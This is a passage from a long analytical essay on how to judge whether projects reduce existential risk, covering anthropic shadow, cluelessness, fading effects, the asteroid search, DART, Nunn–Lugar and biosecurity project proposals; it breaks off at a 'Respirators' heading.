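Natural hazards have a much longer record. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, which would be practically impossible if asteroids and volcanoes carried a 0.1% yearly risk of wiping it out. But only a species that survived can look back at its record, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes the past look safer than it was.

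The simplest model from Ćirković and colleagues can be illustrated with 1,000 imaginary planets. Over a million years, each planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption, and an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their geological record. An estimate of 9% would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and if nobody ever survives an event, no inhabited planet has one in its record. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that nobody survives.

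Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this leaves out half the evidence, because long survival is itself a sign that the planet is safe. If we add another 1,000 planets where the chance of an eruption is only 1%, ten will have one, and people will survive on one of those ten. Now 990 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones have people and a blank record. A survivor who finds a blank record and doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on therefore has odds of about two to one that hers is safe. An astronomer watching from far away, who would have lived to see a fatal eruption, would get the same odds for a planet with no eruption, so the survivor's inability to observe her own extinction doesn't change the odds.

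Thomas also explains why the opposite view is tempting. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she can't learn anything about small fish from her catch. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. He argues that survival is like the second net, because whether anybody is here depends on how dangerous the planet is.

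The underlying disagreement is whether people may count their own existence as evidence. If they may, Thomas has the stronger argument, and ordinary reasoning about probability gives no obvious reason why they shouldn't. The dispute matters less for asteroids than it seems to, because astronomers can count the asteroids in orbit instead of relying on craters, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge. It hardly matters for engineered viruses and AI, which have no geological record to correct.

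### Sharing the credit

A charity that gives out mosquito nets can send them to some villages and not others, then compare the number of deaths. Nobody can run that comparison for existential risk, because there is only one humanity. An evaluator has to argue about what would have happened without the work, usually from interviews and documents, and interviewees tend to remember their own part best.

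The example of Alice's five organisations showed how contributors can count the same success several times. It is just as easy to give nobody credit for a success. Suppose two groups campaign for a law that makes DNA screening compulsory, and either campaign would have been enough. Each group has a counterfactual effect of zero because the law would have passed without it, even though the law would not have passed if neither group had campaigned.

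Economists divide credit in such cases using the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have arrived. The two campaign groups get half each, because whichever came first would have secured the law. If three groups had all been necessary, each would get a third. The shares always add up to the full credit, so nobody counts a success twice.

When two groups are campaigning for the same law, a funder deciding whether to renew one group's grant needs to know what difference the grant would make. If the other group will get the law passed anyway, her money can do more elsewhere. But if each group has its own funder and both reason this way, both campaigns end and the law fails. So she also needs to find out what the other funder will do, which she can do by asking.

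### When the measure improves and the risk does not

Once a law or safeguard is in place, an evaluator can count how many people comply with it. Suppose the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders rises from 60% to 90%. Whether the danger falls depends on the attacker, who might still be able to order from the 10% that don't screen.

| Attacker's behaviour | Chance of finding a supplier that does not screen, before | After |
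|---|---|---|
| Tries one supplier at random | 40% | 10% |
| Tries ten at random | 99% | 65% |
| Knows which suppliers do not screen | 100% | 100% |

The same rise in compliance removes three quarters of the danger from a careless attacker and none of it from a well-informed one. The last few suppliers to comply matter most and are probably the hardest to persuade. (The middle row assumes that a supplier who refuses an order doesn't warn the others.)

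People can also respond to a safeguard in ways that cancel its benefit. A laboratory with better containment may take on more dangerous experiments, in which case its inspection scores would rise but the chance of a leak would stay the same.

Before he wrote about meta traps, Wildeford thought such problems were a reason not to fund work on existential risk at all. He argued against "unproven causes" on the grounds that plausible reasoning often fails even where people can measure the results. An American programme that taught literacy to parents and children together sounded sensible but had no effect. One published estimate put the cost of gaining a year of healthy life by treating intestinal worms at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and correcting them raised the figure to $326.43. He asked why anyone should trust estimates about the far future if estimates can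 be wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred even when researchers can examine the patients.

He added that experts judge well when they get regular feedback, but forecasters of extinction get none. Enthusiasts also tend to overrate their control over events and to like dramatic projects. He compared funding such a project to paying $2 for a chance at $100 without knowing the odds. He advised funding research that would improve the estimates, and otherwise giving to charities with measured results.

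This is a strong argument for distrusting any particular number, but a weaker basis for ranking the options. An estimate with a huge error could be too low as well as too high, though Wildeford was probably right that enthusiasm pushes it upwards. He later came to run an institute for AI policy. His advice also assumes that charities with measured results are the safer choice, which is true only if the unmeasured effects are small.

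### Good or bad on balance

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that the later effects of an action aren't small. She begins with somebody who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time, and so delay or hurry everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, who does different things for a lifetime and has different descendants, so the effects do not die away.

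The later effects don't cancel out either. If 10,000 of them are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will typically land about 80 units above or below zero, which outweighs the one unit of good in helping her across. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping will turn out better than walking past.

She thinks this does little harm to decisions, because people can choose by expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so the two cancel out when people compare the options.

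This relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. James Lenman, whose paper Greaves is answering, rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. A book of unknown colour would have a half chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much smaller chance if the options are all the colours. Greaves replies that people can't do without some version of the principle. For example, medical statisticians often start from a neutral view of whether a drug works. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but thinks it clearly applies to the old lady example.

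She calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness is harder to escape, and arises when a choice between two acts meets these conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think the same of the other act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets and is a favourite of charity evaluators. The standard estimate of its effect counts young children saved from malaria. But those children grow up and have children, and parents who expect their children to live may choose to have fewer. The overall effect on population size is uncertain, and so is whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign money for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health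 care. Together, these effects could be much larger than the benefit to the children saved. The possible good and bad effects don't come in matching pairs, so indifference can't be used to cancel them out.

The respirator stockpile faces the same difficulty. It would help hospitals stay open in a severe pandemic, but it might also make a government more willing to build biological weapons, because its own essential workers would be protected. The arguments for these two effects are not symmetrical, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. The charge that safety advocates sped up AI development raises the same question about past work.

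Greaves allows that a person in such a case may be right to settle on a best guess and act on it. She also explores the view that a reasonable person holds a whole set of probabilities, some implying that the nets do good overall and others that they do harm, and refuses to pick one. She tries several rules for choosing with such a set. The one she finds most promising makes it indeterminate whether giving to the charity is permissible, which would explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable.

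Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, draws a more drastic conclusion. He combines the set of probabilities with the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that gives treats to seriously ill children. A wish cost about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated that about $4,500 spent on malaria nets would save a young child's life. Mogensen argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity to the other.

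Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nets are worth 500 units under one probability in the set and −300 under another, while the wishes are worth 1 under both. The nets are better under one and worse under the other, so the rule gives no preference. Improving the nets enough to add 50 units to both figures wouldn't change this. No realistic improvement in preventing malaria would, because the disagreement comes from the long-run effects. The result is the same for the respirators.

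The conclusion depends on how strict the rule is and on whether the set is wide enough to include both good and bad totals. Someone who thinks the evidence excludes a total of −300 would clearly prefer the nets. Mogensen defends the maximality rule as plausible but does not claim that it is the only correct one, and he concedes that it can permit an option that doesn't come first on any probability in the set. He also allows that someone may find a good answer to the challenge.

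In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about decisions under deep uncertainty, extended the argument. Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss effects that people can name but can't weigh. DiGiovanni argues that many of the consequences that matter have occurred to no one, or only in very vague outline, and he calls this unawareness. Tomasik's altruist of 1800 could not have given nuclear war even a low probability, because he had no concept of it. We can assume that unimagined consequences cancel in expectation, as the old lady's did, only if we have a positive reason to think they are as likely to be good as bad. People have thought of the consequences that were easiest to think of, and nobody can check whether the rest resemble them.

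Other writers argue that cluelessness need not lead to paralysis. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes it as a matter of fragile beliefs, since a person can have a single best guess and still expect it to change a lot as she learns more. That gives her a reason to investigate further before giving. In *Cluelessness and rational choice*, Herlitz (2019) accepts that the aim of doing the most good will sometimes only partly determine what to do, but denies that this is a reason to be sceptical about effective altruism. Greaves ends her paper by noting that decisions about choosing a job or having children meet all three of her conditions, yet most people make them without despair.

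Cluelessness about long-run effects is a poor reason to move money from respirators to mosquito nets, because it applies to both. But it is a reason to give more weight to benefits that an evaluator can see. Someone who ignores the long-run effects of every option can still justify buying nets by their measured benefits, and has a decent reason to buy respirators, which would save lives in an ordinary pandemic. She has little reason to fund a project whose only benefit would come in a catastrophe that may never happen.

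### Effects that fade

Even work that certainly does good may have only short-lived benefits. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics might stop an existential catastrophe and so make a difference for as long as civilisation lasts.

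That difference is open to what he calls exogenous nullifying events. As the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains, they come in two types. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or the world could reach a good state without the research, for instance if another intelligent species evolved after humans died out. Either way, the research no longer makes a difference. In simplified form:

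Expected benefit = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation survives, v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events. The exponential term is the chance that none has happened by year t. If v stays constant, the benefit is p × v ÷ r.

Tarsney bases his deliberately cautious value of p on a calculation about labour. A million dollars pays for 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the work that humanity will do in the next thousand years. He sets p at 2 × 10^−14, which assumes that all that work together could change the chance of survival by one percentage point.

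If eight billion people go on living on Earth in full health, the pandemic research matches the health programmes only if nullifying events happen less than once in about 60 million years. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so that its value grows with the cube of time. In that case, the research does more good than the health programmes if nullifying events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (an annual rate, r, below about 0.000135).

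The answer depends heavily on p. Todd once estimated that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which makes p about 10^−7 for each million dollars, five million times Tarsney's cautious figure. With Todd's estimate and eight billion people on Earth, the research would overtake the health programmes if its effect lasted about 13 years. Tarsney reports Todd's estimate for comparison and warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

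He concludes that work on the far future does well if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable assumptions it does well only because of minuscule chances of an astronomical payoff. Many people don't want to stake money on such chances.

Extinction is permanent, which gives work to prevent it an advantage over other attempts to shape the future. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that extinction has a clear "lock-in" mechanism, whereas the case for most other long-run improvements needs a more speculative story about how they would persist. For example, a later government could repeal improvements to a country's laws.

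Extinction is permanent, but preventing it once does not make survival permanent. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk recurred every century, a civilisation saved today would last about 550 years on average. That is a yearly risk of 0.18%, more than thirteen times the rate at which Tarsney's research breaks even in the spreading civilisation, so with his cautious value of p, the health programmes would be the better choice. Anyone who claims that the benefit would last for millions of years therefore has to argue that the danger will pass. The permanence of extinction also does not affect whether a given project prevents it.

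### Risks that outsiders cannot check

The discussion so far depends on there being a sizeable risk to reduce. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that there is, and one of his complaints is that he can't examine the evidence. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said he had pressed effective altruists for a detailed argument that a pandemic could end humanity, and they had answered that it was too dangerous to share. He said he then asked a senior member of the movement why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response.

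A secret argument may still be a good one, and Snodin accepted that some relevant work might be too dangerous to publish. But outsiders can trust a secret argument only as far as they trust the judgement of the person keeping it secret. A reviewer with a security clearance and no stake in the answer could help, if both sides agreed to trust her.

Thorstad also objects to what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Researchers studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and found each unlikely to cause extinction. In his view, that should have lowered estimates of the total risk. Effective altruists instead moved their concern to future AI and engineered pandemics, where there is much less evidence to examine.

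Suppose a proofreader checks 49 pages of a 50-page book and finds no mistakes. If she knows the book has a mistake, it must be on the last page. Otherwise, the 49 clean pages suggest a careful author, so the last page is probably clean too. Thorstad thinks existential risk is like the second case, because nobody has independent grounds for believing that the total risk is high.

His point is sound but limited, because evidence about one hazard may not apply to another. Asteroid impacts are rare because of how asteroids move, which tells us nothing about AI. Human resilience is relevant to all the hazards, though. People live across the planet and can invent vaccines, which makes some pandemic scenarios less plausible. Thorstad adds that he can name only one mammal that a pandemic wiped out, a species of rat on a single island. But nobody designed those diseases to kill, so the record is stronger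 evidence about natural pandemics than about engineered ones.

Pierson and Gibert told him that a correct prediction of Moon landings would have sounded absurd in 1750, and that somebody has to look for the few true claims among the many false ones. He replied that what matters is how often the searcher mistakes a false claim for a true one. Suppose 1,000 alarming claims include ten true ones, and a careful reviewer accepts 80% of the true claims and only 5% of the false. She ends up with eight true claims and about fifty false ones. Acting on all of them could still be worthwhile if a real danger is terrible enough, but she should expect most of her projects to address dangers that don't exist.

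They also mentioned surveys in which forecasters and specialists put the risk this century at between 1% and 5%. Thorstad answered that the individual estimates vary widely, and that the high ones dominate an average. If nine people say one in a million and a tenth person says 10%, the mean is about 1%. This is a good reason to distrust means but a weaker reason to distrust medians, since a single extreme forecaster can't move a median much. Thorstad conceded that calling a claim extraordinary mostly means that he finds it implausible to begin with, and his opponents start with different assumptions.

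Engineers can partly make up for the lack of evidence. They estimate the chance of reactor accidents that have never happened by working out which combinations of failures would cause one and testing the parts separately. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the generators fail independently, the reactor loses all power once in 100,000 years, because 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

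The calculation can be badly wrong if the generators don't fail independently. Suppose one power cut in a thousand comes with a flood that drowns both generators. Floods alone would then cause a total loss of power once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the first calculation suggested. In 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all of its backup generators. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of, which is DiGiovanni's worry on a smaller scale.

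The method works well for hazards whose parts exist today. For example, a tester can send disguised orders to DNA suppliers or measure how long a respirator's filter lasts. It works much less well for AI systems that nobody has built yet, because they may fail in different ways from current ones.

### Four questions for any project

An evaluator who can't measure existential risk can still ask about things that leave evidence:

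1. What did the work produce?
2. Who acted differently because of it?
3. What changed in the hazard, or in people's exposure to it?
4. What would have happened otherwise?

For exposure, the third question should include people's ability to survive the hazard, so that it covers work like the respirators.

Suppose a charity writes free DNA-screening software, which anyone can inspect. Twelve suppliers install it, which shows that it is being used, provided they leave it switched on. To find out whether it makes them harder to fool, a tester sends the twelve suppliers forty disguised orders for fragments of dangerous viruses before they install it, and forty more afterwards. If thirty orders get through the first time and eight the second, those suppliers have become much harder to fool. The tester should also check suppliers that did not install the software, in case attackers go to them instead.

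The last question takes more research. Perhaps five of the twelve suppliers had already signed contracts for an equally effective commercial program. In that case, the charity changed the outcome at seven suppliers and gave the other five the same protection somewhat sooner or more cheaply. If a law was about to make screening compulsory, the charity's effect on the seven may also have lasted only until the law took effect.

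## What do the best-documented reductions in catastrophic risk look like?

Two of the clearest cases are the search for dangerous asteroids and the dismantling of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Both are documented in catalogues, recorded votes and official counts, so an evaluator can answer the four questions here more fully than for most projects.

### The search for large asteroids

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and a few left scars in its atmosphere larger than the Earth. According to Astronomy (2025), the impacts alarmed Congress and NASA enough to start a systematic search, and in 1998 Congress ordered NASA to look for near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe if they hit. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, some 20% of the total. By August 2025 they had found 874, and NASA's *Near-Earth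 Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) put the number still undiscovered at about 50, which makes the search about 95% complete.

Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they have missed by counting re-detections. If they search the sky without using the catalogue and find 100 large asteroids, 95 of which are already in it, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. This assumes the missing asteroids are as easy to see as the known ones, which isn't quite true. Some take almost exactly a whole number of years to go round the Sun, so the Earth can be in the wrong place to see them every time they come by.

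Astronomers can also simulate the search. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) uses records of 10,033 nights at nine surveys, which show how likely a telescope is to notice an asteroid of a given brightness and speed. Astronomers can then invent a population of asteroids with realistic orbits and calculate what share the real surveys would have caught.

The record for smaller asteroids is much worse. In 2005 Congress set NASA the goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the agency had found about 45% by April 2025. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office with help from one contractor. An asteroid of that size could destroy a city but not humanity, so missing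 the deadline matters little for existential risk.

### A lower estimate and the same rocks

The search has lowered our estimate of the risk without moving any of these asteroids, much as a clear scan lowers a doctor's estimate that a patient has cancer.

The 2016 paper estimates that a near-Earth asteroid has, on average, about a 4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth each year. About 720 large asteroids were still undiscovered in 1998, so the chance that one of them would hit within a century was about 1 in 3,500. With 50 undiscovered, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. This rough calculation assumes that the undiscovered asteroids have average orbits and that the known ones will all miss. Astronomers can check the second assumption because they can calculate most known asteroids' orbits about a century ahead.

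If astronomers had found a large asteroid on course for Earth, the estimated risk would have risen, but the search would have been far more valuable because people would have had time to respond.

It is harder to judge what would have happened without Congress's order. Astronomers had found 200 large asteroids before it, and they would surely have found more anyway. The order probably brought the reassurance forward by years, or perhaps decades. No large asteroid turned out to be coming, so a delay would have done no harm, but nobody could have known that in advance.

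### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid about 60 metres across and named it 2024 YR4. Within weeks they estimated that it had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimate peaked at about 3% in February 2025, then fell within days to 1 in 20,000. The planetary scientist Richard Binzel declared the danger over in *'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*.

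The asteroid's orbit stayed the same, but the estimated chance of an impact rose and then fell as new observations narrowed down where the asteroid would be. After a few weeks of observations, astronomers know an asteroid's future position only to within a long, thin strip of space. Suppose the strip is 1.2 million kilometres long and the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres across, lies somewhere inside it. If every point is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If more observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. When the strip shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

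Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032, and it had become too faint for telescopes on the ground until 2028. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report observing it with the James Webb Space Telescope on two days in February 2026. They cut the uncertainty by a factor of about 32 and found that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. They also ruled out any impact with the Earth in the next hundred years.

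The case shows that people act on such warnings. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) explains that the international warning network issued its first notice of a threat and astronomers ran an intensive observing campaign. If the chance of an impact had kept rising, governments would have had to decide whether to launch a spacecraft at the asteroid.

The size of that something depends heavily on how much time is left. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) derives a formula for the mass of the spacecraft required. In simplified form:

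Spacecraft mass = (asteroid mass × shift needed) ÷ (3 × β × impact speed × time left)

The impact speed includes only motion along the asteroid's path. Rubble thrown backwards by the impact pushes the asteroid forward, as exhaust pushes a rocket, and β measures how much this adds. If β is 3, the asteroid gets three times the push it would get from the spacecraft alone. The other factor of 3 arises because a small change in speed also changes the size of the orbit, so the asteroid gets further ahead or behind with each lap.

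The paper assumes an asteroid mass of 290,000 tonnes and a β of 3. A spacecraft of about 50 kilograms, hitting at 5 kilometres a second four years before the asteroid would reach Earth, would shift it by 1,000 kilometres. Shifting it from the centre of the Earth to the edge would take about 330 kilograms. The same shift would take 1.3 tonnes with one year left and nearly 16 tonnes with a month left. Early detection is therefore very valuable, provided a spacecraft is available.

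Many smaller asteroids still arrive without warning. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, an asteroid 60 to 130 metres across, on the day it passed Earth inside the Moon's orbit. NASA plans to find more of these asteroids with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for the heat of those too dark to see easily by reflected sunlight. The Inspector General reports that a funding shortage delayed the telescope's launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The Space Review reported that it would launch no later than June 2028 and possibly as early as autumn 2027.

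Grav, Mainzer and Masiero (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expected the catalogue of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres to be about 76% complete after NEO Surveyor's five-year survey. NASA expects to need 10 to 12 years of operation to reach the 90% that Congress asked for, which would make it nearly two decades late.

### Moving an asteroid

NASA has shown that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 its DART spacecraft, which weighed about 500 kilograms, hit Dimorphos at about 6.1 kilometres a second. Dimorphos, which is 151 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid called Didymos, posed no threat. NASA chose it because the result would be easy to measure. A small change in an orbit around the Sun can take years to show, but telescopes on the ground could time Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos before and after the impact.

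Before NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, the asteroid took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit its larger companion, Didymos. NASA had set a change of 73 seconds as the minimum for success. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, which ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) describes as far more than experts had predicted. The surprise was largely due to rubble flying off the surface. The asteroid gained three times the momentum the spacecraft carried (a β of 3), so the rubble provided about two thirds of the push. Without it, the orbit would have shortened by about 11 minutes.

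One spacecraft like DART would often be too little to deflect even an asteroid the size of Dimorphos away from the Earth. Dimorphos moves around Didymos at about 17 centimetres a second, and shortening its orbit by 33 minutes corresponds to a change in speed of roughly 2.7 millimetres a second. The same change, made ten years before an asteroid was due to hit the Earth, would shift its position on arrival by about 2,600 kilometres, less than half the Earth's radius. In such cases, defenders would need a heavier spacecraft, several of them, or more time.

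Larger asteroids are much harder to move because mass grows with the cube of diameter. An asteroid one kilometre across has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos if it is equally dense, so the same impact would change its speed by only 1/290 as much. One ten kilometres across, roughly the size of the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs, has about 290,000 times the mass. DART is therefore good evidence that people could save a city, but weak evidence that they could prevent an extinction. The main protection against the largest asteroids is still that very few exist and astronomers have found most of them.

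It is also uncertain how other asteroids would respond. Nobody can calculate β exactly without knowing the mass of Dimorphos, because the same change in speed takes a bigger push on a heavier body. The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has now arrived to measure that mass, and the mission team presented the first results on 25 November 2026. Hera's images show a stadium-sized crater spanning the asteroid's whole width, according to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026). Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair.

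The boulders matter for planning because they suggest that a spacecraft much heavier than this 500-kilogram one might break up a loosely packed asteroid of the same size, and some of the pieces could still hit the Earth. Hera is to move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, one carrying a radar to look inside an asteroid.

The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that space officials had no way to deflect an asteroid, more than three years after the DART test. In terms of the four questions, DART produced a tested method and a measured deflection, but the hazard to the Earth will change only if governments build more spacecraft and launch one when they need it.

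### The research behind Nunn–Lugar

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Some of them were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which were about to become separate countries. That December the United States agreed to help pay to secure and destroy the Soviet weapons under the Nunn–Lugar Act, named after senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

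Private foundations had spent years paying for research on the problem. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) traces their role using memoirs, foundation documents and a doctoral dissertation. Carnegie Corporation of New York began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a think tank, $5 million in 1989. Their grants supported a group of experts that included Ashton Carter at Harvard and William Perry at Stanford. In 1991 Carter's team completed *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which examined how control over Soviet nuclear weapons could fail if the country broke up and recommended that the United States pay to prevent that failure.

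Nunn was already worried. He had visited Moscow after the failed coup of August 1991 and proposed an aid bill with the congressman Les Aspin, but they had to withdraw it because many members of Congress saw it as charity for an old enemy. Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar. Carter stayed to draft a new bill with the senators' staff. He repeated the briefing for 16 senators at a breakfast on 21 November, and by the end of the month the Senate had approved the bill 86 to 8. Nunn and Lugar called it the most abrupt change of opinion they had ever seen in the Senate.

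Several things besides Carter's briefing changed in the few weeks between Congress rejecting the first bill and accepting the second, so comparing the two bills can't isolate the briefing's effect. Lugar, a Republican, had joined Nunn, a Democrat, and the new bill was more narrowly about weapons. Four Soviet visitors had come to Washington between late October and mid-November to ask for help, and Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. In an account published by Russia Matters, Nunn names the trip to Moscow as one of three influences on his thinking.

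Soskis concludes that Nunn might well have passed a similar law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. He thinks the speed could have been decisive, because the Soviet Union was about to collapse. Speed does seem to have been decisive for the vote, since Congress was a few days from its recess. But a few months' delay might not have left many more weapons unguarded. In March 1992, three months after the president signed the law, Nunn, Lugar and the experts were still travelling to Russia and Ukraine to look at the problem.

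Other writers whom Soskis quotes are also careful about assigning credit. A case study in Joel Fleishman's casebook on foundations warns that drawing "a straight line" from the grants to the law would be a gross oversimplification. A former member of the Harvard team said that Congress might have lacked the content for a bill without the study, that the researchers could never have made law without the senators, and that the two groups might never have connected without years of earlier meetings. Commonwealth Club less cautiously credits the whole approach to the Harvard and Stanford scholars. Much of the evidence comes from participants or the foundations themselves, who have reason to remember their role as large.

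The grants still look like good value. They were meta-level work that paid for a document and also acquainted scholars with senators, which let a briefing become a draft bill in one day. Perry later became Secretary of Defense, and Carter became an assistant secretary responsible for the programme. This is close to Dafoe's field-building model, in which much of the value of research lies in the people it prepares.

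### Fewer weapons and the chance of extinction

The results were unusually easy to count. DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon agency that ran much of the programme, gives these totals for May 2013:

| Weapons | Number around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
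| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |

A submarine that workers have cut up can't launch missiles, so the middle steps of this theory of change are about as solid as any in the field. Deactivating warheads is less final, because contractors separated them from their missiles and moved them to secure sites in Russia but did not necessarily destroy them.

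The counts also don't show how many weapons would have been eliminated without the programme. Moscow had already agreed to deep cuts when it signed the START treaty in July 1991, before Congress passed the law. But a bankrupt government might have left old missiles in their silos, and American money probably made the cuts faster and the storage safer. Dividing the credit between the treaty and the programme would need the kind of historical work that Soskis did for the foundations.

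The programme's effect on existential risk is much harder to estimate. The risk from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that the war permanently ends civilisation. Removing warheads mainly lowers the second chance, and probably by less than the counts suggest. By the scorecard's figures, about 5,700 of the 13,300 warheads were left. If commanders would aim the first thousand at the largest cities, each additional thousand would add less destruction, so removing it would prevent less.

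The programme may have done more to lower the chance of a war starting. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the weapons on their soil, leaving three fewer governments that could use them or lose control of them. Better guards and locks also reduced the risk of theft, which most worried Carter and the senators. A stolen warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but it would end humanity only if it set off a much larger war.

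Most of Soskis's sources say that the law helped to avert a nuclear catastrophe. No stolen Soviet warhead has ever exploded, but thieves might have failed even without the programme, so we can't tell from the absence of a disaster how much the programme contributed.

### Why these effects were visible

In both cases people understood how the hazard worked. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead, and everyone knew what a missile needed in order to fly. People could also count the asteroids and missiles, and so measure how much work remained. A count of asteroids even makes it possible to estimate the cost of defending against them, as Jason Matheny did in 2007. Finally, identifiable people had the power to act. Congress gave NASA an order, and sixteen senators came to a breakfast. Historians can look up how they voted and study what changed their minds.

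An engineered pandemic has few of these features. Nobody can count viruses that nobody has designed yet, and the person who might release one is unlikely to announce it. If funders insisted on evidence as good as the evidence for asteroids, they would end up mostly funding work on asteroids, which make up only part of the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives to all natural risks together. On his numbers, removing a thousandth of the risk from AI would do as much good as removing every natural risk. (His figure for asteroids would probably be somewhat higher if nobody had done the search.)

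The longtermist community did not exist when Congress passed these laws, so neither effort would have answered Snodin's question. His sceptical friend could fairly say that Nunn was protecting his own country from a danger he could see. The foundations' work is harder to dismiss, because Carnegie set out to make nuclear war less likely in 1983, when nobody there could have known that the Soviet Union would collapse eight years later. Carnegie's grantees had a plan ready when it did.

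## Which concrete projects address engineered pandemics and the loss of food supplies?

In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* (2022), Snyder-Beattie and Alley listed work that people could start before anyone knew which pathogen to expect. They proposed a centre for early detection, much better protective equipment, new ways of sterilising air and surfaces, and refuges that would keep some people in permanent quarantine. They also wanted to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but had a staff of four and no way to check that countries complied. They weren't ready to recommend large vaccine or drug projects, partly because some of that research could help an attacker.

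They thought most of these projects could each cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% or more of its current level. If Ord is right that engineered pandemics carry a 1 in 30 risk this century, each project would lower that risk by about 1 in 3,000. But they didn't explain how they reached the 1% estimate, and said they hadn't investigated the particular ideas thoroughly.

A reader asked why nobody had written such a list three to five years earlier. Someone who had worked in the field for eighteen months replied that the focus on purely defensive projects was recent, and that these are much safer to discuss in public than vaccines or antivirals. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint about secrecy, since an outsider can examine a respirator without learning anything about how to make a virus.

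### Respirators

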